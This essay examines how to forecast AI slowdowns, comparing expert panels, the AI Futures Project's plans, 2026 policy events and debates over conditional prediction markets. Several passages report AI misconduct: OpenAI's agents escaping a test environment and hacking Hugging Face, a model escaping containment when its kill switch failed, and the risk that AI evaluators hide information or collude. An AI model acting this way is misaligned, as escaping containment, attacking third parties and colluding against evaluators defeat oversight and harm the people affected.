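| Chance of a slowdown if TED-AI is due in 2027 | Chance of a slowdown if TED-AI is due in 2030 | TED-AI by the end of 2028 | TED-AI by the end of 2030 |
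|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 35% | 85% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% | 75% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 95% |

The average delay is 7.2 months in every row, yet the forecasts for 2028 differ by as much as 20 points. If governments mostly act when they have time, as in the middle row, slowdowns mostly delay the later dates. The forecast becomes more spread out, with a larger chance of both TED-AI very soon and a long wait. If fear of rapid progress drives policy, as in the bottom row, slowdowns delay many of the earliest dates and the forecast becomes narrower.

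The panel offers some support for the middle row, because the forecasters with the shortest timelines tended to give mandated slowdowns the lowest chance. This also suggests a mismatch in Oscar's calculation, since the pooled forecast includes people whose timelines are presumably longer than the AI Futures Project's. Somebody who accepts the project's dates should probably give more weight to the forecasters who gave lower probabilities, at least on government mandates, and would then expect a shift of less than 7 to 9 months.

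### Other estimates of a slowdown

The *AI 2040* scenario recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project considers "plausible enough to aim for". The summary of Kokotajlo's interview in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the team's estimate as 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports a slightly lower range of 3–15% from a supplement to the scenario. The first range may be higher because it includes outcomes similar to Plan A.

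The supplement also covers the alternatives. Lifland estimated how long each plan would make the period between an automated coder and an AI capable of taking over, assuming that the attempt begins in early 2029. Five of the authors then gave the chance that each plan happens:

| Plan | What happens | Automated coder to AI capable of takeover | Chance, across five authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown with transparent research | About 6 years | 3–15% |
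| B | United States sabotages China's AI programme and spends the added lead on safety | About 2–3 years | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation buys time, without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 8–25% |
| C | Leading company spends part of its lead on safety, without domestic regulation | About 1.1 years | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25–50% |

An indefinite international shutdown falls under "Other" and has no separate figure.

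Only Plans A and B add a year or more of delay compared with the race in Plan D. Their combined chance is between 11% and 30%, and the Swift Centre panel's 19% is close to the middle of that range. The agreement is loose because the supplement measures the delay to a different milestone and leaves shutdowns out of the sum. Still, it's mildly reassuring that a panel of generalists and a group of AI specialists who want a slowdown reached similar numbers.

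All five authors consider the full-speed race the most likely single path, but only Thomas Larsen gives it as much as 50%. Lifland gives it 25% and Kokotajlo gave it 30%, and both also publish forecasts that assume no substantial slowdown. Even if Plan C is too mild to count as substantial, the probability they give this assumption rises only to somewhere between 35% and 50%, so by their own estimates it could easily fail. That matters less for dates as early as 2027, because a plan that begins in 2029 would come too late to change them.

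Kokotajlo revised some of these odds within weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The host of an interview recorded on 3 August by Lawfare, a law and national security publication, reported that Kokotajlo had since raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D from 30% to 20%. The other seven points that Plan D lost must have gone to other outcomes. The incident apparently did much more to persuade Kokotajlo that governments and companies would do something than that they would agree on a treaty.

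Kokotajlo remains doubtful about anything ambitious. In the earlier interview, from late July, he said it was unlikely that there would be a major deal with China or that companies would be made to go significantly slower than full speed. His team has run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. The American and Chinese players sometimes agree on a drastic shutdown, though usually only after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue. A shutdown at that stage comes too late to delay TED-AI. Governments could therefore be considerably more likely to take drastic action eventually than to delay TED-AI.

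Timing may also explain why Scott Alexander's 40% for a well-designed American and Chinese pause is much higher than the *AI 2040* team's estimate for Plan A. Alexander expects AGI several years later than Kokotajlo does, which gives diplomats more time. His pause might be less demanding than Plan A, which requires companies to publish nearly all their AI research.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its LEAP panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act due to take effect in August 2026, and to Anthropic's decision to withhold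 its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate the use of a product rather than its release.

These probabilities are much higher than the Swift Centre panel's 19%, but a restriction on release needn't delay TED-AI. A company could keep the restricted model inside its own data centres and use it to develop the next one. Losing revenue might eventually slow the company down, but in the meantime it could use the computing power that would have served customers for research. Using 50% in the formula as the chance of a slowdown would therefore be a mistake.

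The question also excludes government actions taken after a model's release. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because both models were already out. The experts might well give higher probabilities today because they have since seen that order and the Hugging Face incident.

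The same survey provides a rough check on the idea that a long slowdown needs a warning shot. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031, apparently on the condition that one happens by 2050, which makes the overall chance by 2031 about 16%:

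0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

If a year's delay required a disaster on that scale before TED-AI arrived, 19% would look too high, since some disasters would come too late and others would lead to no slowdown. But smaller incidents may be enough. The Hugging Face hack led Kokotajlo to cut his probability of a full-speed race by a third, even though it was far below the survey's threshold.

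## Why is AI policy hard to forecast?

AI policy depends on a few people, who often act in response to events whose timing nobody could have predicted. History offers little guidance on how often governments slow a technology down, and a published forecast can change what governments do. Enough time has passed to check the forecasts from the 2023 workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute.

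### A test case from 2023

About 20 professional forecasters and subject-matter experts took part. The organisers described four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause to human extinction, and asked the experts what might lead to each. Small groups then estimated the chances of various policies and their possible consequences. On average, five or six people answered each question, so the medians Aldred reports are rough.

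| Event | Median forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Requirement from October 2023, repeal in January 2025 |
| Joint statement by three of the largest labs, committing to constrain development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% | Arguably happened in May 2024 |
| US compute restrictions by 2025 | 10%, or 30% after a "moderate catastrophe" | Did not happen |
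| Compute restrictions by 2027 | 15% | No federal limit, with under four weeks left |
| Rule against models calling their own interfaces by 2027 | 7% | No federal rule, with under four weeks left |
| Usage-tracking firmware on chips by 2028 | 7% | Still open |
| US–China treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 16% | Still open |

The reporting requirement came less than six months after Aldred published the forecasts. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to the Mercatus Center, section 4.2 of the order used the Cold War-era Defense Production Act to impose testing and reporting requirements on developers. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), developers would have reported every quarter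 on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their plans for the next six months. The rule was still a proposal that November. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded the order it was based on.

Whether 15% was a bad forecast depends on what the question meant. The event happened if a requirement at any time before 2026 counts, but not if the requirement had to be in force when 2026 began, at least at the federal level. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The 15% forecast scores 0.72 on the looser reading and 0.02 on the stricter one, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every question.

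The joint statement is just as hard to score. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The pledge came more than two and a half years before the deadline and sounds like a commitment to constrain development, but the companies chose their own limits, and the two governments rather than the companies announced it.

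The first five forecasts in the table add up to about one expected event (0.15 + 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.97, using the 10% for the early compute restrictions). Unless a restriction arrives in the last weeks of the year, the actual number will be zero, one or two, depending on how one reads the questions. Five events are too few to show whether the participants were well calibrated.

The conditional forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, are mostly untestable because the United States hasn't adopted the policies they assume. Assuming a rule against models calling their own interfaces lowered the forecast probability from 90% to 67%, and also assuming export controls that made it illegal to open-source the most powerful language models lowered it to 60%.

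The export controls seem to contribute only seven points, but that is misleading. The participants gave the interface rule a 7% chance and the two policies together a 5% chance. So in most of the futures with an interface rule, export controls existed as well. If *x* is the chance of self-improvement with the interface rule alone, then:

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.02 × *x* = 0.07 × 0.67

This gives *x* ≈ 0.85. Taken literally, this means the interface rule alone would lower the chance by only about five points. The participants probably didn't intend this, since the medians come from separate questions. But governments often adopt policies in packages, and a forecast conditional on one policy then includes some of the effect of the others.

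### A few people decide

One person's decision tends to be harder to forecast than a large group's, because individual changes of mind can average out in a group. If 100 legislators each had an independent 60% chance of supporting a bill, a majority would support it about 97% of the time, whereas if one president has a 60% chance of signing an order, the forecast stays at 60%. Real legislators aren't independent, but their changes of mind still tend to average out.

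American AI policy in 2026 depended on a very small group of people. In May the White House had a draft order on advanced AI. An earlier outline had asked companies for 90 days' access to new models before release, but the administration dropped that version after companies complained of overregulation, Defense One (2026) reported. The order Trump signed on 2 June asked for 30 days of voluntary access. It also prohibited licensing and preclearance requirements, which Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interpreted as a sign that the administration wanted to see advanced systems without having to approve them.

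Ten days later the government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. A forecaster who had read the order carefully would probably have thought this unlikely. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that legislators consider how such a compulsory measure affects companies' willingness to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

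The president's public position was no easier to predict in September. On 12 September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed slower AI development. Two days later Trump called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). At the end of the month he hosted several of the same executives and signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with them. He compared it to a constitution, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026).

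Trump's words changed much more than the law did. The safety commitment has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding" while continuing to oppose federal legislation, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined President Macron's talks on AI safety in Paris, but the United States didn't sign the resulting declaration. A forecaster who ignored the speeches and predicted no binding federal limits would have done well that autumn, but the same approach would have missed the suspension in June.

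Congress was also hard to predict. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that 51 days before the midterm elections, legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI. By the end of September, Johnson was calling consensus "elusive" and the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete.

Company leaders are another small group. The workshop gave Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about a 25% chance each of publicly opposing an AI race by 2025. In September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Each leader's statement made the next less risky. A forecaster who treated the four leaders as independent would have missed this effect and thought the outcome extremely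 unlikely.

### Incidents

The workshop's participants repeatedly returned to the idea that a warning shot could make governments adopt policies they would otherwise reject. This makes a policy forecast partly a forecast of accidents. If one reads the 10% for compute restrictions as the chance without a moderate catastrophe, a 20% chance of such a catastrophe gives an overall figure of 14%:

0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.14

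The participants put the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030 at 80%. With that figure and the same conditional probabilities, the chance of restrictions would be 26%. Two people could therefore agree entirely about how politicians respond to disasters and still give probabilities of restrictions that differ by a factor of nearly two.

The policy response is hard to predict even after the incident has happened. Duball credits the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents with starting that year's push for AI safety. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the leaders of the big companies called for a slowdown only in September, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. The first joint response from the White House and the companies was the unenforceable pact at the end of that month. A forecaster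 who knew about the hack could easily have predicted a much stronger reaction and failed to anticipate the effect of a single resignation.

Outsiders also lack some of the evidence. According to a *New York Times* report that Duball summarises, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the hack, and executives had pushed for faster testing. People with access to those emails could have made a better forecast of an incident, and hence of policy, than any public panel. (An incident can also change the pace of AI directly, which complicates any attempt to isolate the effect of the policy that follows.)

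### Few precedents

Forecasters like to begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but a deliberate slowdown of frontier AI has almost no precedents. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately across the whole frontier. If they are right, governments have no record of using such tools.

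Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from little data. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* years, the rule gives it a (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of happening next year. Suppose a forecaster counts no government-mandated slowdowns since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Four years without one gives a chance of 1/6, or 17%. Counting from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI, gives 70 years and a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%. The two estimates differ by a factor of twelve, and the rule doesn't specify which starting date to use.

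Other technologies supply more cases but raise the same difficulty. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that the United States and China would soon exchange AI inspectors, because the United States set up its On-Site Inspection Agency for nuclear arms only in 1988, over 40 years after the public learned what nuclear weapons could do. The comparison is reasonable for an agreement that needs inspectors in rival countries' data centres, but poor for a president who wants to stop a single American company. That can happen very quickly, as it did in June 2026.

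### How long law takes

The group's blog post claimed that the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation. Another reader replied that no existing statute clearly allows this. The president might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court has ruled 6–3 that it doesn't authorise peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act is meant to increase factory output, and courts might reject the novel use of it to restrict data centres.

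Even with legal authority, an agency would have to publish a draft rule, collect comments and answer them, which the commenter said routinely takes 12 to 24 months. Companies could then sue. A new statute would first need to pass through several committees and usually get 60 votes in the Senate. The commenter estimated that the whole process would take four to six years. If it started at the end of 2026, an enforceable rule would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2032. The AI Futures Project's median dates for an automated coder are all earlier, between 2027 and 2030.

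The commenter cited laws passed after financial scandals as examples of unusually fast legislation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting came about eight months after Enron collapsed. The commenter put the Dodd-Frank Act at 15 months after the financial crisis, but the president signed it 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed.

In reply, another reader pointed out that Congress can pass emergency bills within days, as it did after the 11 September 2001 attacks and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The reader added that in 2026 the executive branch had already told AI companies what to do without waiting for a new law.

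Both sides have a point, because they have different kinds of policy in mind. An order to stop is much quicker to write than a rule that must define which training runs are too large, who measures them and what happens to offenders. The Biden administration's quarterly reporting rule wouldn't have restricted anything, yet it still wasn't final nearly 15 months after the executive order that called for it. So if timelines are short, a government that acts in time will probably act bluntly and in an emergency. Forecasters who study how bills usually progress could easily underestimate the chance of a sudden halt and overestimate the chance of a carefully designed limit.

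### What counts as a slowdown

AI companies signed several safety pledges in the autumn of 2026, and any of them could count as the start of a slowdown under a loosely worded forecast. The Joint Commitment in September covered internal controls and outside auditors, whom the companies can apparently choose. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but agreed no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Google and Meta didn't sign. In December, several developers accepted the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that LaCasse describes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

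None of these pledges clearly commits a company to build anything later than it otherwise would. The Seoul commitments of 2024 came closer because they included a promise not to develop a model in some circumstances, but hardly anybody called them a slowdown at the time. A forecasting question about whether companies will "agree to slow down" might therefore be resolved by the tone of their statements rather than by what they commit to do. Berkowitz noted in September that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

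Actions can be ambiguous too. A TechSpot headline from September reported that OpenAI had paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. Such a pause is deliberate and stops work on frontier models, but it may not delay superintelligence at all if it lasts two weeks and the company uses the time for other research.

The workshop's definition of "moderate catastrophe" has a similar problem. Aldred defines it as a disaster, or several within 30 days, that leads a head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. By that test, a minister's public statement could matter more than the damage. Macron said in November 2026 that AI posed "real risks to our collective security" and that people had already seen this, so whether the Hugging Face hack qualifies depends mostly on whether one calls it a disaster.

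A good question would specify an observable act, such as a law that forbids training runs above a stated size for at least six months, but it would miss other ways of slowing AI development. The Swift Centre's panel instead forecast the length of the delay in months, which covers every way of slowing development but is almost impossible to observe.

### Forecasts that change policy

AI policy is hard to forecast partly because forecasts about AI can change it. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, though there is no good evidence that it changed any of his decisions. The statement on extinction risk that prominent AI researchers and executives signed in May 2023 is a clearer case. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed several steps towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the warning (Fisher and Severini,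 *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

Forecasts can also have the opposite effect. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI reinforces itself, because people who expect an enormous prize compete to reach it first. A prediction of superintelligence by 2028 might persuade one government to negotiate and another to double its AI spending. It's hard to know in advance which effect will be larger, and both may influence the same readers.

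If alarm does lead to restraint, an accurate public forecast has to allow for its own influence. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance by some date without a treaty and 10% with one. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the chance of a treaty is equal to whatever probability of superintelligence the forecasters publish. If they publish 80%, the treaty becomes likely and the true chance drops to 24%. If they then publish 24%, governments relax and the true chance rises to 63%. Only a forecast of about 47% stays true after publication:

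0.10 × 0.47 + 0.80 × 0.53 ≈ 0.47

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, there is a public forecast that remains correct after readers react to it. Finding that forecast requires knowing how readers will react, and nobody knows that for AI.

President Kennedy's warning about nuclear proliferation is a famous example from outside AI. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, he said he feared that "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25. Kennedy was describing what might happen without effective policy, though people often quote his numbers as a failed prediction.

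Governments did then adopt policies to limit nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. There were at most seven nuclear powers at the end of 1975, and there are nine today. The 1975 count includes India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal.

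It is unclear whether Kennedy's warning, or even the treaties, prevented a dozen countries from getting the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under American pressure, which supports the view that policy made a difference. But Sweden abandoned its programme largely for its own reasons, and many countries that could have built weapons never seriously tried. Kennedy's numbers were probably too high even for a world without the treaties, but nobody can say by how much. If a slowdown delays superintelligence, it will be similarly hard to tell how accurate the no-slowdown forecasts of 2026 were.

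### Regulation triggered by forecasts

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes making the link between forecasts and policy explicit. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI "evaluators" with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier company. Each evaluator would estimate the probability of specific dangerous events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if each company's research continued as planned. If the estimated risk crossed a threshold, regulators would intervene, most naturally with a pause on frontier development and a human audit. Development could resume once the forecast risk of doing so had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

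The scheme's main advantage is that regulators could act before a disaster happens or tests reveal that a model already has a dangerous ability. Evaluators would also see the kind of private evidence that the public lacked before the Hugging Face hack. Policy would be easier to predict too, because a pause would depend on a published rule rather than a president's discretion.

Abaluck specifies the forecasts as precisely as contracts on a prediction market. One example is a forecast of whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model without enhanced biological safeguards. Because the forecast applies only if development goes ahead, a pause wouldn't make it false, which avoids the circularity of the treaty example.

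Forecasts high enough to cause a pause matter most, but after a pause nobody can find out whether they were right. Abaluck would test the evaluators on more frequent events, such as model release dates and benchmark results. That would help, though skill at predicting benchmarks might not carry over to predicting catastrophes. In Abaluck's analysis, the best language models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters, so he wants human forecasts alongside the models' forecasts at first.

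Companies would have a strong motive to hide information from the evaluators, and AI models might also hide information from the evaluators or collude with them. Abaluck suggests penalties, audits and a mixture of evaluator models that companies can't identify. He doesn't settle on a threshold for action, though he says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. He also concedes that a high risk shows only that some action is needed. To choose the right policy, regulators would need to know how the risk would change under each option.

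### Forecasting one's own decisions

When a president asks for the probability of a slowdown, the answer depends largely on what the president decides. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that people shouldn't assign probabilities to options they are still choosing between.

One argument for this view concerns betting. If a president gives herself a 30% chance of signing a treaty, she should be willing to pay any price under $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if she signs. But she can guarantee the $100 by signing, so the price she would pay reflects her intentions and her greed more than her estimate of the evidence. Levi also worried that an agent who is sure she will choose rationally, and already knows which option is best, must give the other options a probability of zero. It is then hard to see in what sense she is still choosing.

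Alan Hájek disagrees in his 2016 reply, *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He thinks the betting argument ties belief too closely to bets. A bet can disturb the belief it is meant to measure, but that doesn't show the belief never existed. It would also be strange if a person's expectations about her own behaviour vanished whenever she began to deliberate and returned when she stopped. The president's advisers might reasonably give the treaty a 30% chance based on her record, and she could do the same because she has seen that record too.

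Hájek seems right that people can predict their own choices, and planning often requires them to. A president considering a ten-year treaty should ask whether she and her successors will keep enforcing it. The repeal of Biden's order shows that a successor may not. Still, Levi's view contains good practical advice. A 30% chance that the president will sign is no reason for her to sign or not to sign, and if she treated it as one, she would be letting a prediction replace her decision.

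The difficulty is greater for people with a little influence, such as campaigners and AI company employees. Some people refuse to estimate the probability of a pause because a low or high number could weaken their resolve, just as a married couple might refuse to estimate their chance of divorce. An individual can avoid this problem by estimating how likely a pause would be if she did nothing. For one campaigner among thousands, the answer will barely differ from the ordinary forecast. But if every campaigner reasons that way and gives up, a pause becomes much less likely than any of them estimated.

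Forecasters can recommend a policy even when they expect it to fail. The AI Futures Project recommends an agreement between the United States and China, though it gives the agreement a low probability. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen.

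## Does the probability given a policy show what the policy would do?

The probability of superintelligence given a policy, P(S | policy), often doesn't show what the policy would do. It is the probability a forecaster should give to superintelligence after learning that governments have adopted the policy. The policy may slow AI development, but its adoption is also evidence about the state of the world. For example, governments that have just signed a strict treaty have probably seen something frightening, which may itself mean that superintelligence is close. Somebody deciding whether to sign needs to know only what the treaty would do.

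### Seeing and doing

The same problem arises in medicine. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight notes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that people with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But those with high levels are also richer and thinner, and they smoke less. Randomised trials, which assign the vitamin by chance, suggest that it lowers the risk of death only a little. The rest of the difference comes from confounding, because wealth and general health affect both vitamin levels and survival.

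The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two ideas. P(S | policy) is how often S happens in the possible worlds where governments adopt the policy, for whatever reason. P(S | do(policy)) is how often S would happen if the policy were imposed in every possible world. The effect of the policy is the difference between P(S | do(policy)) and P(S | do(no policy)).

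In an invented example, AI progress is either fast or slow. Fast progress causes more alarming incidents, which makes governments more likely to adopt the policy.

| AI progress | Share of possible worlds | Chance that governments adopt the policy | Chance of S without the policy | Chance of S with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Slow | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |

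The policy works well in both cases. If nobody had it, and then if everybody did, the chance of S would be:

P(S | do(no policy)) = 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.60

P(S | do(policy)) = 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.35

Imposing the policy therefore cuts the chance by 25 percentage points. For the conditional forecasts, imagine 100 possible worlds. Governments adopt the policy in 40 of them, of which 30 are fast and 10 are slow. The 60 worlds without the policy consist of 20 fast ones and 40 slow ones. So:

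P(S | no policy) = 20/60 × 0.90 + 40/60 × 0.30 = 0.50

P(S | policy) = 30/40 × 0.60 + 10/40 × 0.10 = 0.475

Both conditional forecasts are accurate, but they are only 2.5 points apart, a tenth of the policy's real effect. The policy looks almost useless because governments mostly adopt it in worlds where superintelligence was already likely. If they adopted it in 70% of fast worlds instead of 60%, the conditional forecasts would be about 49% with the policy and 46% without it, and the policy would appear to make superintelligence more likely.

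The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose half of possible worlds have strong political will to slow AI and half have weak will. Where the will is strong, companies are already cautious and governments are taking other measures, so S has a 40% chance without the policy and 30% with it. Where the will is weak, the chances are 80% and 70%. The policy lowers the chance by 10 points in both cases. But if governments adopt it in 60% of the worlds with strong will and 20% of the others, the conditional forecasts are 67% without it and 40% with it. The policy then appears to lower the chance by 27 points, nearly three times its real effect.

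Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* describes a 2022 play-money market that put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and implied a chance of 5.4% if it didn't. A no-fly zone might have raised the risk by leading NATO and Russian planes to clash. But declaring one would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and perhaps willing to send tanks as well. Similarly, a president who bans large training runs is probably the sort who would restrict chips too.

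Both biases can be present at once, and you can't tell from a pair of conditional forecasts which is larger. The workshop's 90% and 67% could overstate or understate the effect of an interface rule. Oscar warns of the first bias in estimates of catastrophic risk, because more dangerous worlds tend to have more warning shots and therefore more slowdowns.

### The debate about conditional markets

The economist Robin Hanson wants governments to choose policies by comparing conditional forecasts. He published the idea in 1999 and later named it "futarchy". For an AI treaty, traders would bet in two markets on some outcome that people care about. The first market would refund all bets unless governments signed the treaty, and the second would refund them unless governments refused. Governments would sign if prices in the first market implied a better outcome than prices in the second.

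Dynomight objects that such markets can at best produce conditional probabilities, which are the wrong basis for a decision. A blogger called Anders_H had already argued in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) that this problem could lead a society run by futarchy to make a wrong decision, and Hanson himself had listed "decision selection bias" among the potential problems in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*. Dynomight argues that the bias would remain even if the market made the decision, though many people had assumed it would disappear.

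Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads. At the end, the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund everybody who bet on the other. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a trader who expects somebody to discover which way B always lands should pay more for B. The trader will win if B always lands heads, and will get a refund if it always lands tails, because its price will collapse.

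Bolton Bailey turned this into an actual experiment, in which the organisers revealed B's true nature 24 hours before the markets closed. Traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, although the prices were right by the time the market closed. Dynomight then proposed a version in which the error can last until the end. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the markets close immediately and an equal chance that the organisers reveal the truth about B. If the markets close first, the organisers flip B whichever kind it is. If the revelation comes first, they flip B only if it's the heads coin. The fair price of B before any revelation is therefore:

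0.59 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74

A market that closed that day would pick B at 74 cents over A at 60, and would be choosing the worse coin.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices in both versions are badly biased. He thinks the problem is avoidable because it arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and somebody then uses that information to decide. If the decision uses only information that traders already have, the conditional and causal estimates agree. In the example of fast and slow progress, traders who knew that progress was fast would compare 90% with 60% and get the effect right.

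In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson gives the example of a board that knows more than the market about whether to fire a chief executive. Market prices can then favor keeping an executive whom the board should fire. Hanson designed this example as a worst case, and he finds that the problem is rare in the other cases he tries. He recommends letting insiders trade and announcing clearly when a decision is coming.

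Another reply, from the commenter So8res, is that a trader who bids B into first place can't assume that somebody else has discovered that B is the heads coin, because the trader's own bid may have caused the high price. So traders should bid an option into first place only if they believe it's better. On this view, prices for unlikely options may be wrong, but the market still picks the best option. Dynomight accepts that a trader who knows she is the last to bid has a reason to bid honestly, but worries that everybody would then wait until the last second.

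*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* sides with Dynomight and argues that a market can create its own confounding even when it has full control over the decision. Its example is an economic bailout that would help but that people associate with a coming crisis. Traders would take the market's approval of the bailout as a sign that other traders expect a crisis. They therefore expect worse times with the bailout than without it, and the market rejects it. A trader who bet only on the bailout's effects would lose money. A strict AI treaty is much like the bailout in this respect.

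The argument seems weaker close to the decision, when traders can see which option is winning and the result will reveal little new information. There is also little evidence from real markets. In the mid-2000s, Ford let employees bet on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Traders were far too optimistic about the features with low prices. The post suggests they assumed Ford would test only good ideas. But Ford never showed some of the features to customers and may have cancelled those bets, which could also explain the result.

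Hanson may well be right that a carefully run market can avoid most of the bias, but the forecasts of superintelligence published in 2026 don't meet his conditions. He says to avoid having decision-makers learn more between the forecast and the decision. These forecasts come years before any treaty, and governments will learn a great deal about AI in the meantime, some of it alarming.

### Remedies for a one-off treaty

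The surest remedy is to decide at random, because a coin toss doesn't depend on how fast AI is progressing. Governments wouldn't have to do this often. In one scheme Dynomight describes, the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, a coin toss decides the policy and the bets count. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker can do anything, including follow the market. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests making as few as one in a thousand decisions at random.

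The bets must count only in the random cases. If governments in the example tossed a coin 5% of the time but bets counted every time, the apparent effect would rise only from 2.5 points to 3.7. Yet making random cases rare may invite manipulation. The post on futarchy as a parasite describes a hypothetical contractor that props up the market price of its own bid to win a government contract. If bets count only 1% of the time, the contractor could risk about 160 times the contract's value and still expect to break even. Defenders of the scheme reply that a proportionally larger subsidy would attract traders seeking to profit by betting against the contractor.

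Deciding at random is not much use for estimating the effect of a treaty between the United States and China. Neither government would agree to it, and a forecaster has no way to commit them to it. Hanson also suggests a less demanding version, which is to reject approved changes at random about 5% of the time, but both governments would then have to risk abandoning a finished treaty.

Hanson has also proposed election markets in which bets count only if the vote is very close, when the result is nearly random. Bets on a treaty, which needs a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, could conceivably count only if it passed or failed by a vote or two. But the market would then estimate the effect of a treaty that barely passes, which may have less support and weaker enforcement than one that passes easily.

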